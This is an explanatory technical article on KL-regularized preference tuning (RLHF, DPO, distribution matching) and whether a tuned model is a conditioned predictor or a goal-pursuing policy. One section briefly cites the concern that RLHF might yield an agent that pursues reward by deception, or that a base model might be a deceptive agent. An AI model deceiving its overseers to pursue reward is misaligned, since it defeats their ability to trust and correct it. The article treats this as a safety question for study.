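# Is KL-regularized preference tuning Bayesian conditioning or goal pursuit?

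## What is preference tuning, and what is the dispute about?

Preference tuning further trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to score responses roughly as human raters would, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a wider family of preference methods, which also includes direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model on the preference pairs, with no separate scoring model.

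RLHF usually trains a model to maximize the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model under this objective is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted, in the same form that Bayes' rule gives for updating a belief on evidence. Some researchers conclude that RLHF conditions a text predictor and does not create an agent with a goal. Others take the words "reinforcement learning" literally and see the tuned model as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that training has shaped to obtain reward.

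### The stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It does so one token at a time:

π(y₁ … yₙ) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a computer draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats. Given a prompt x, the model defines a distribution π(y | x) over whole responses y. (We omit x below where it makes no difference.) A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. This training adjusts the model's parameters to make a very large body of writing as probable as possible.

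A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should learn that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The base model already gives some probability to both the right answer and the wrong one, and tuning is meant to select between them.

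OpenAI's InstructGPT illustrates how this selection works. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, written π0, and researchers measure the tuned model's distance from it in later stages.

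The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r.

Rankings contain no numbers, so the fit needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

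P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal reward, raters split evenly. With a gap of one unit, they choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and with a gap of two units, 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The fitted model roughly predicts what raters will choose. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data was not used in training with 69.6% accuracy.

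The last stage is reinforcement learning. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples responses to a further 31,000 prompts, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability toward the responses that scored higher. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. Specialists call this a bandit setting because the response can't influence any later state of the world.

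### The objective and its penalty

During that last stage, training seeks the model π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0), with y drawn from π

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. Maximizing it alone would put all probability on the highest-scoring response. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for diverging from π0. With a small β, the model can move far from π0 for a little extra reward, while a large β keeps it close.

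The definition is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)). In words: draw outcomes from p, and average the logarithm of how much more probable p makes them than q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that only two responses exist, A and B, that π0 gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the tuned model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

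Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so the divergence is not symmetric. RLHF uses the direction in which the penalty for ruling out a response is finite. For a model that produces only A, that penalty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because π0 sometimes produces a response that the tuned model never does.

Now let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, with β = 1. The untouched reference model scores 0.5 on the objective. The 90/10 model scores 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532, and the model that always says A gets only 0.307. The maximum, 0.620, lies at about 73% A and 27% B. It comes from a general formula, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, already stated:

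π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This π* is the reward-tilted distribution. In the example A has weight 0.5 · e and B has weight 0.5, and e/(e + 1) is 0.73. (Bradley–Terry gave the same figure for a gap of one unit because, with two responses and an even start, the formula reduces to σ.)

Bayes' rule has the same shape. For a hypothesis h and some data,

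P(h | data) = P(data | h) · P(h) / P(data)

P(h) is the prior, the belief held before seeing the data. P(data | h) is the likelihood, how probable the hypothesis makes the data, and the left-hand side is the posterior. Replacing hypotheses with responses, the prior with π0 and the likelihood with exp(r/β) gives the formula for π*. Someone who thought A and B equally probable, and then saw evidence 2.718 times as likely under A as under B, would also end up giving A a probability of 73%.

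### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) introduced the penalty into this line of work in *Sequence Tutor* to improve recurrent networks that generate melodies and molecules, not to do Bayesian inference on human preferences. They trained a network on data, froze a copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to train another network on the rules of music theory, or on measures of how drug-like a molecule is, while penalizing divergence from the frozen copy. They combined data with rewards because hand-written rewards are incomplete and training on data alone had produced melodies that wandered. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, is the one above divided by β, which they write as c. The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for departing from a "prior policy". The term combines "prior", from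 Bayesian inference, with "policy", from control theory, and the later dispute is between these two interpretations.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the objective to chatbots. The rewards came from users' reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies or the length of the conversation. They described the aim entirely in terms of agents, as a system "intrinsically motivated to produce positive reactions in its human conversation partner". The human was part of the environment, and training counted expected reactions in later turns as well as the next one. This is a richer setting than InstructGPT's, where the model gives one response and receives one score.

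Ziegler and colleagues then combined a large pretrained model (GPT-2, with 774 million parameters), a reward model fitted to human choices, and the KL penalty. With 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was vivid description. According to the paper, the penalty encourages varied output and keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. Coherence was also part of the task, but the raters judged only style, so the penalty had to maintain coherence by keeping the model near the original.

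Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty for a narrower reason, to limit over-optimization of the reward model. They also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training, which recovered some of the performance lost on standard benchmarks. The InstructGPT models were trained with this mixture, so their full objective has a third term. The formula for π* applies only to the objective without that term.

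The Bayesian interpretation entered the discussion of RLHF mainly through *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which argues that the KL penalty turns reward maximization into approximate inference.

### A reweighted predictor or a policy

On the predictor reading, the tuned model is still a predictor, but tuning changes which text it predicts. A prompt conditions a language model on the opening words of a document, whereas preference tuning would condition it less directly, roughly on the response being one raters would approve of. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than an agent. They judge the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

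The dispute matters for safety. If the hypothesis holds, developers can ask which conditional a given reward selects, and design the reward to select a safe one. If RLHF instead produces an agent optimizing for reward, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to think that adjusting the conditional would stop the agent from pursuing its objective, possibly by deception.

The policy reading starts from the training procedure. PPO raises the probability of outputs that earned reward, whether or not they were accurate predictions of anything. A network trained this way might come to pursue a goal, meaning that it chooses outputs for their expected effect on some outcome and changes them when that effect changes. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) classes RLHF models as "agent models" and finds that, while generating, they put nearly all of the next-token probability on a single token, much more so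 than base models. This finding supports the policy reading less than the term "agent models" suggests, because a reweighted predictor also concentrates its probability when rewards differ sharply or β is small.

Part of the dispute is about which objective to choose. The blog version of the Bayesian argument, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, drew the objection that the best action is usually not random, so a system doing a job well should often settle on its single best output. On this view, the reward should include variety if users want it, and keeping the model close to web text is a stopgap. One reply was that feedback may never become good enough to optimize without restraint, in which case staying close to existing data would be valuable protection. Another traced the disagreement to whether one wants a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a distribution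 over texts. Resolving these questions would not show what an existing training run has produced.

### Optimum, training result and mechanism

Three factual questions also tend to run together, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One question is mathematical: what is the optimum of the objective? The formula for π* gives the answer, provided that the model can represent any distribution.

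Training may also fall short of the optimum, because real networks cannot represent every distribution and training stops after a finite time. Ziegler and colleagues checked this gap in a case where they knew the true reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a passage sounds. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the number in their main experiments, the tuned model's reward was well below the optimum for its divergence from the reference model. Much longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences because it would have required too many samples. They also report that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The optimum for a fixed reward and β has only one divergence,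 so unless the runs' reward models differed a good deal, some runs had not reached it.

The remaining question is how the resulting model works inside, and therefore how it will behave in situations that training did not cover. Different computations can produce the same output distribution. One network might model a helpful writer and report what that writer would say, while another might estimate how a rater would score each candidate answer and sample accordingly. If both match π* on the training prompts, the objective assigns them the same value, because it averages only over those prompts. They may respond differently to an unfamiliar prompt. The same uncertainty applies to a base model before any tuning, which Hubinger and colleagues say could be a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of human authors or a deceptive agent, among other possibilities.

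Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), defends the Bayesian view and makes this distinction explicitly. Korbak writes that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit, and that it is a stronger claim to say models trained in practice are best seen as conditional models. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about getting from the first claim to the second. They suggest that if the theoretical result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the conditioning hypothesis true. That step needs the extra premise that a network which matches the posterior on its training prompts also arrives at its answers by prediction, and continues to do so on other prompts.

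## Why does the KL penalty turn reward maximization into approximate Bayesian inference?

Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for π* in 2019 without a derivation or reference. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved it in a few lines of algebra in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The Bayesian interpretation depends on that proof.

### Deriving the optimum

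Write J(π) for the objective, the average reward minus the penalty. With both terms under one sum,

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π0(y))]

The trick is to express the reward through π*. Taking logarithms of π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · ln Z

Now put this into the sum. π0 cancels, and because the probabilities π(y) add up to 1, ln Z comes out as a constant:

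J(π) = β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π*(y)) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on π0, r and β. So maximizing J means minimizing the divergence from π*. (The divergence in the penalty is a different one, from π0.)

KL divergence is never negative. For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, and so

−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(y) · ln(π*(y)/π(y)) ≤ Σ π(y) · (π*(y)/π(y) − 1) ≤ 0

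J is therefore at most β · ln Z, and only π* reaches that value.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives uniqueness differently, from the strict concavity of J in π. It adds that if π0 gives every response some probability, so does π*, and that the optimum therefore cannot collapse onto a few responses. The first claim is right, but some of those probabilities can be very small, so the optimum can still come close to collapsing. An example with three responses shows this, where the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

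| Model | Reply 1 (reward 0) | Reply 2 (reward 1) | Reply 3 (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

For β = 1 the weights are 0.70, 0.25 · e ≈ 0.68 and 0.05 · e² ≈ 0.37. They sum to Z ≈ 1.75, and dividing by Z gives the second row. The best achievable J is ln 1.75, or 0.56. The reference model scores 0.35, which is 0.21 below the best, and this gap equals its divergence from π*. A model that always gives the third reply scores 2 − ln 20, or about −1.00.

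At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still gives the first reply a probability of about three in a hundred million, so users would almost never see it.

### From the optimum to variational inference

Even if a real network can't represent π*, the identity for J still holds for any π. Among the distributions the network can represent, the one with the highest J is therefore the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). If π* is a posterior, maximizing J is variational inference, because it approximates the posterior by the closest distribution the network can represent.

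Korbak, Perez and Buckley also derive the objective in the other direction, starting from Bayes' rule. Shift the rewards so that none is above zero, which leaves π* unchanged, and suppose that some yes-or-no event O has probability exp(r(y)/β) given the response y. (What O stands for when the rewards come from human raters is a separate matter.) With π0 as the prior, Bayes' rule makes π* the posterior given O, and the overall probability of O is Z. Dividing the identity by β and rearranging gives

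ln P(O) = J(π)/β + KL(π‖π*)

Since the last term is never negative, J(π)/β can't exceed ln P(O). This makes it an evidence lower bound, and raising such a bound is the standard way to do variational inference. In the example with β = 1, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, the likelihoods are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and P(O) is 0.237, so ln P(O) is −1.44. The untuned model gives a bound of −1.65, so tuning can raise it by at most 0.21.

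The equivalence extends to individual training steps. Developers usually fold the penalty into the reward, so the reward for a response y becomes r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π0(y)). Unlike a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, this adjusted reward depends on the model's own parameters. Such a dependence generally adds a second term to the gradient, but Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that here the extra term averages to zero. An ordinary policy-gradient step, which raises the probability of responses in proportion to their adjusted reward, therefore also reduces KL(π‖π*). An observer watching the updates could not tell whether the developer had set out to maximize reward or to approximate a posterior.

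### Collapse without the penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They first argue that without the KL penalty, the model collapses onto the best response. The average reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so moving probability from a worse response to a better one always raises it. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent the collapse, because the collapsed model is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

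In one experiment in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) tuned GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". The reward for each text was its probability under the original model if it passed and zero if it failed. The tuned model wrote the same sentence in all 10,000 samples, as the theory predicts, since one text has the highest reward.

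When the reward was pass or fail, plain reinforcement learning produced strings that repeat phrases like "high quality performance". The theory does not predict this, because all passing texts earn the same reward, so a fluent and varied model that always passes has the same average reward as a repetitive one that always passes. Training still ended at the repetitive one. The argument about the optimum therefore explains some of the observed collapse, and the rest comes from which of the tied optima training reaches.

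### Is collapse a fault?

Paul Christiano, a co-author of Ziegler and colleagues' paper, accepted much of the analysis but objected that the best action is usually not random. Someone who draws several samples for one problem wants them to differ, and Christiano argued that the right reward in that case is for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. Repeating a failed answer earns little under that reward, so even a deterministic model would vary its attempts. Christiano thought the penalty was mainly useful for keeping the model exploring and for keeping it from changing faster than the reward model could follow.

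The replies defended the prior more than randomness. If web text is already roughly in line with human preferences, a reward model only has to be accurate on similar text, which is easier than judging arbitrary strings. For someone who wants an accurate predictor of the world, staying close to the data is part of the goal. Korbak later added that closeness to human text might keep a system's reasoning understandable to people. These are reasons to distrust the reward or to want something other than the highest reward, but none of them shows that the single best answer would be bad if the reward were perfect.

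The original paper answers this directly in a footnote, with two reasons. First, a full distribution over outputs lets users measure the model's uncertainty, which is fairly well calibrated for large models. Losing this is a real drawback of collapse. Second, the single most probable output is often poor in tasks such as translation. But Christiano was defending the output with the highest reward, which is different from the most probable output.

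A reward that scores one response at a time can't express every goal. Suppose half of a model's biographies should be about women. Average reward is linear in the model's output probabilities, so any reward on single texts that made a half-and-half model optimal would make an all-male model and an all-female model equally optimal. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues consider this a basic limit of reward maximization. Christiano's proposal to put diversity into the reward avoids this limit by scoring repeated attempts in light of earlier answers.

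Another way to avoid mode collapse is to let the reward depend on probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, keep the penalty and give a bonus to good answers that are rare under π0. They pick the most probable good answer z as an anchor and replace the reward of every other good answer y with r(z) + β · ln(π0(z)/π0(y)). If two good answers have reference probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05 and β is 1, the rarer one's reward is ln 5, or about 1.61, higher than the anchor's, which makes the two equally probable in π*. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and more diversity for both language models and models that generate molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, so the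 model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward. The KL term is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, only to keep the model near its reference.

These methods support Christiano on the main point, that one can write diversity into the reward. They also give the other side some support, because GX-Chen and colleagues chose their bonus by first writing down the distribution they wanted and then working out which reward would produce it.

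### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak, Perez and Buckley divide tuning into modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, and inference, which means producing samples from it. They recommend doing the modelling first. A tuned model can then fail because the target doesn't match what people want or because training doesn't get close to the target, and these failures need different repairs.

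Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a dialogue system must never curse, let b(y) be 1 when a response contains no curse and 0 when it does. The target is then

π*(y) = π0(y) · b(y) / Z

Responses that pass the test keep their relative probabilities, and the others get zero. This filtered model is the reference model conditioned exactly on passing the test. If the second of the three replies fails because it contains a curse, the other two end up with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07.

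Sampling from a filtered model takes no training. Rejection sampling draws a response from π0, discards it if it fails, and draws again. To handle rewards, it instead keeps each response with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the example with β = 1, it keeps the three replies with probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the kept responses follow π* exactly. It keeps about 24% of all draws, which equals P(O).

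The most persuasive part of the case for the conditioning view is that rejection sampling gives the same distribution of outputs as perfectly successful RLHF, yet nobody would describe discarding drafts as training an agent. But rejection sampling leaves the original predictor unchanged and selects drafts with a separate test, while tuning builds the selection into the network's weights. The target distribution doesn't determine what computation the tuned network uses to make that selection.

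The practical reason to train is to save compute. For example, Khalifa and colleagues required their model to use the word "Wikileaks", which appeared in 8 of every 100,000 texts from the original GPT-2. Rejection sampling would need about 12,500 drafts for each text it kept.

Separating modelling from inference also allows tuning in stages, with the posterior from one stage serving as the prior for the next, as Korbak proposes in the thesis. If a developer tunes π0 with reward r₁ and coefficient β₁, then uses the result as the reference model for tuning with r₂ and β₂, and each stage reaches its optimum, the final distribution is proportional to π0 · exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂). Successive pieces of evidence combine in the same way under Bayes' rule.

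### Matching a target without maximizing reward

The last argument in the paper relies on Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), a method that Khalifa and colleagues introduced. A developer using GDC sets constraints on the model's output as a whole, such as that every text is about sports and half of them mention a woman. GDC's target is the distribution that satisfies these constraints with the smallest divergence from the original model. When the only constraint is a test that every text must pass, the target is the original model filtered to the texts that pass. When a constraint sets a proportion, the target is π0(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)) / Z, where φ(y) is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not, and the algorithm adjusts λ until the proportion is correct. This has the form of π*, with λφ in place of r/β.

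GDC trains the model by sampling texts, weighting each by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the sampling distribution, and raising the model's probability of the heavily weighted texts. This minimizes the forward KL(target‖π), whereas RLHF minimizes the reverse KL(π‖target).

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the model can't match the target. Suppose a target gives probability 0.5 to each of two good replies and none to a bad one, and a crude model can only give one good reply every time or choose evenly among all three. The reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69, for repeating one reply and infinite for choosing evenly, so minimizing it selects repetition. The forward KL is infinite for repeating one reply and 0.41 for choosing evenly, so minimizing it selects the more varied option, which gives the bad reply a third of the time.

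Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to large networks. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the narrowness of models trained to solve reasoning problems to reverse KL. They trained models with divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL to prove theorems in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs. Models trained near the forward end proved the most theorems when allowed 256 attempts at each, while those trained near the reverse end did best with a single attempt. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that a flexible enough model reaches the same target from either direction, and that a narrow result often means the target was narrow. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, found that no divergence they tried was best throughout,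 although the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between the two KLs, often beat forward KL by a wide margin.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues conclude that GDC matches a distribution and does not maximize a reward. Its updates look like reinforcement learning with a reward of P(y)/π(y), where P is the target before division by Z. But the average of this reward over the model's own samples is Σ π(y) · P(y)/π(y) = Z for any model that gives every response some probability. Training cannot be maximizing this average, because it is the same for all such models.

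### What the double dissociation shows

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use GDC to support what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimization leads to degenerate text, and divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, and that calling it reinforcement learning only redescribes it.

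In a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology, damage in one place impairs one ability and spares another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. The argument about RLHF concerns only one outcome, whether the method "works", but the experiments measured two. In Khalifa and colleagues' 17 tests, plain reinforcement learning quickly reached the highest rate of texts meeting the constraint but lost fluency and variety. GDC kept the variety, but its average rate of meeting the constraint was still below 100% after 30,000 steps. These results suggest a double dissociation in which the reward makes texts meet the constraint and closeness to the original model preserves their variety.

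GDC also uses a reward in the broad sense, since the test b enters its target just as exp(r/β) enters that of RLHF. Without that reward, minimizing the divergence from π0 would just give back the untuned model. GDC shows that a developer can put preferences into a model without maximizing an average score, but it leaves open whether maximizing the score contributes anything in RLHF. No experiment on RLHF could settle that, because by the identity for J, reward maximization and divergence minimization have the same optimum and the same gradient, so each can equally be called a redescription of the other.

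The claim that divergence minimization works well also needs qualifying. Khalifa and colleagues tested KL-penalized PPO, which is variational inference on the Bayesian view. Across the 17 tests, it got slightly more reward than GDC, but its output was less varied and its training was much less stable. In the "very positive" test, two sentences made up 7,978 of its 10,000 samples, one of them 4,418. This repetition came from PPO's failure to approximate its target, not from the target itself. With a pass-or-fail reward, π* preserves the relative probabilities of passing texts, so one sentence could reach 44% of the output only if it already made up at least that share of the original model's passing texts. By contrast, the samples that the paper prints from GDC, which came closer to the filtered model, occurred once each. Separating modelling from inference makes this diagnosis possible, even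 though the result counts against one half of the double dissociation.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives theoretical support for the same conclusion. It studies a model that mixes an old behavior, with weight w, and a new one. When training minimizes forward KL from data on the new behavior only, and the two behaviors don't overlap, the loss contains the term ln(1/(1 − w)). This term shrinks as w falls, so training erases the old behavior. Minimizing reverse KL to a target that includes the old behavior preserves it, as does minimizing forward KL once the training data includes a share of old examples. Minimizing a divergence therefore preserves the old behavior only if the target includes it. In RLHF, the KL penalty puts π0 into the target, so the result supports one part of the double dissociation, that the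 penalty matters.

A standard reinforcement learning technique has also improved GDC. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues subtracted a constant baseline from each sample's weight to make the updates less noisy. In a test that required the word "amazing", with 256 samples per update, GDC with the baseline got the word into half of its texts after a million samples, while GDC without it never did.

The remaining advantage of the Bayesian description is that it covers rejection sampling, GDC and RLHF in the same terms and prompts developers to ask which distribution they want. It is less useful when a model's outputs affect its later inputs, as when the model uses tools or talks with a user.

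### Limits that the authors concede

Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account takes the reward model as given, although reward models have exploitable errors and reflect the views of whichever raters the developer hired. They say it offers little guidance on choosing training settings. They also say it does not explain why, in RLHF experiments at Anthropic, the average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL(π‖π0) during training.

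The formula for π* does go some way toward explaining this. When the tilt is slight, the gain in average reward over π0 is about s/β, where s is the variance of the reward under π0, and the divergence is about s/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ √(2s) · √KL

If rewards under π0 follow a normal distribution, the relation is exact for any β. Rewards in the three-reply example aren't normally distributed, but the gain divided by √KL is still nearly constant, at 0.92, 0.98 and 0.95 for the three values of β. However, this calculation compares the optima for different values of β, while the regularity concerns successive stages of a single run with the reward and β fixed. To explain the regularity, the Bayesian account would also have to show that a model training toward one posterior passes close to the posteriors for larger values of β. The derivation of π* doesn't determine which path training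 takes.

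## How does DPO follow from the same formula, and what does it prove?

The formula for π* turns a reward into a model. It can also be inverted to calculate, from a tuned model and its reference, a reward for which the tuned model is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this inversion. RLHF fits a reward to the raters' comparisons and then searches for π*. DPO instead expresses the reward in terms of the model, so fitting the comparisons directly produces the tuned model.

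### Deriving the loss

The proof in the last section already wrote the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · ln Z

On its own this is of little use, because Z is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, and all responses to a prompt share the same Z. When one reward is subtracted from another, β · ln Z cancels:

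P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β · ln(π*(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − β · ln(π*(y₂)/π0(y₂)))

Only probabilities under two language models remain, and these are cheap to compute. DPO puts the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which raters preferred y₊ to y₋, define the margin

m = ln(π(y₊)/π0(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋)/π0(y₋))

The DPO loss is the average of −ln σ(β · m) over the collected pairs. It is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with β · ln(π(y)/π0(y)) in place of r(y). Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward.

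We can check this with the three-reply example from the last section. With β = 1, the optimum raises the second reply's probability from 0.25 to 0.389 and the third's from 0.05 to 0.211. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.44 and 1.44. They differ by 1, as the original rewards do, so the model predicts that raters prefer the third reply to the second σ(1) ≈ 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, the logarithms differ by 2, and multiplying by β gives 1 again.

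In practice, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model, ask raters which one they prefer, and then minimize the loss on this fixed set of pairs, so the model generates nothing during training. If the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred responses so that π0 resembles the source of the data.

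### What a training step does

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

gradient = −β · σ(−β · m) · [∇ ln π(y₊) − ∇ ln π(y₋)]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor σ(−β · m) weights each pair by the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong outcome of the comparison. At the start of training π equals π0, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 when it is 3 lower.

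The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose the model in the example has reached π*. Of the comparisons between the second and third replies, 73% favor the third, and each of these has a weight of 0.27. The other 27% favor the second, and each has a weight of 0.73. Frequency times weight is the same for both groups, so their updates cancel and the model stops changing. Without the weight, the net update would always favor the third reply, and the probabilities would never settle. Rafailov and colleagues report that an unweighted version can make a language model degenerate.

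### Can the implicit reward express every reward?

Rafailov and colleagues show that writing the reward as β · ln(π/π0) does not limit which preferences or optimal policies can be represented, even though probabilities must sum to 1 and rewards need not. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards give the same predicted preferences and the same π*, so neither the comparisons nor the RLHF objective distinguishes between them.

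"Direct Preference Optimization" proves that, under mild assumptions, each class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form β · ln(π/π0). The proof constructs this member by taking any reward r in the class, finding its π*, and subtracting β · ln Z(x) from r. The result is β · ln(π*/π0), by the formula for the reward above. In the example, ln Z is 0.56, so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. The constructed reward is the only member of its class for which the weights π0 · exp(r/β) sum to 1 without being divided by Z.

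*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the standard derivation fixes how noisy the raters are. If raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/s), where a larger s means noisier choices, and the developer wants a KL coefficient of λ, then the coefficient in the DPO loss should be λ/s. The standard derivation sets s to 1. Raters with s = 2 would prefer the third reply to the second only 62% of the time, and DPO with β = 1 would treat the reward gap as half its true size. The preference data can't determine s separately from the scale of the reward, so a given β corresponds to a known KL penalty only if someone has chosen a value for s.

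### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a task with a known reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, gave it the openings of other reviews, and used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of continuations and score the results. Across 22 training runs, they varied the strength of the constraint, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and a target divergence between 3 and 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest average reward at every divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

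At a given KL divergence, no model can achieve a higher expected reward than the reward-tilted distribution. PPO with the true reward therefore fell short of the optimum, so the experiment showed a failure of training rather than a flaw in the target. When GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, it preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%.

Later comparisons reversed this ranking. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO beat DPO in all of their tests, from dialogue to programming contests. They traced PPO's earlier weakness to implementation details, and used large batches, normalized estimates of how much better than expected each response was, and a reference model that slowly follows the model in training. With a moving reference, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original π0,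 so some of PPO's advantage over DPO may come from training toward a different distribution.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online methods, which sample from the current model during training, with offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Across four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, online methods generally performed better at equal divergence and reached higher peak performance. The 2023 result is best read as evidence about that year's PPO runs.

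### What the derivation settles

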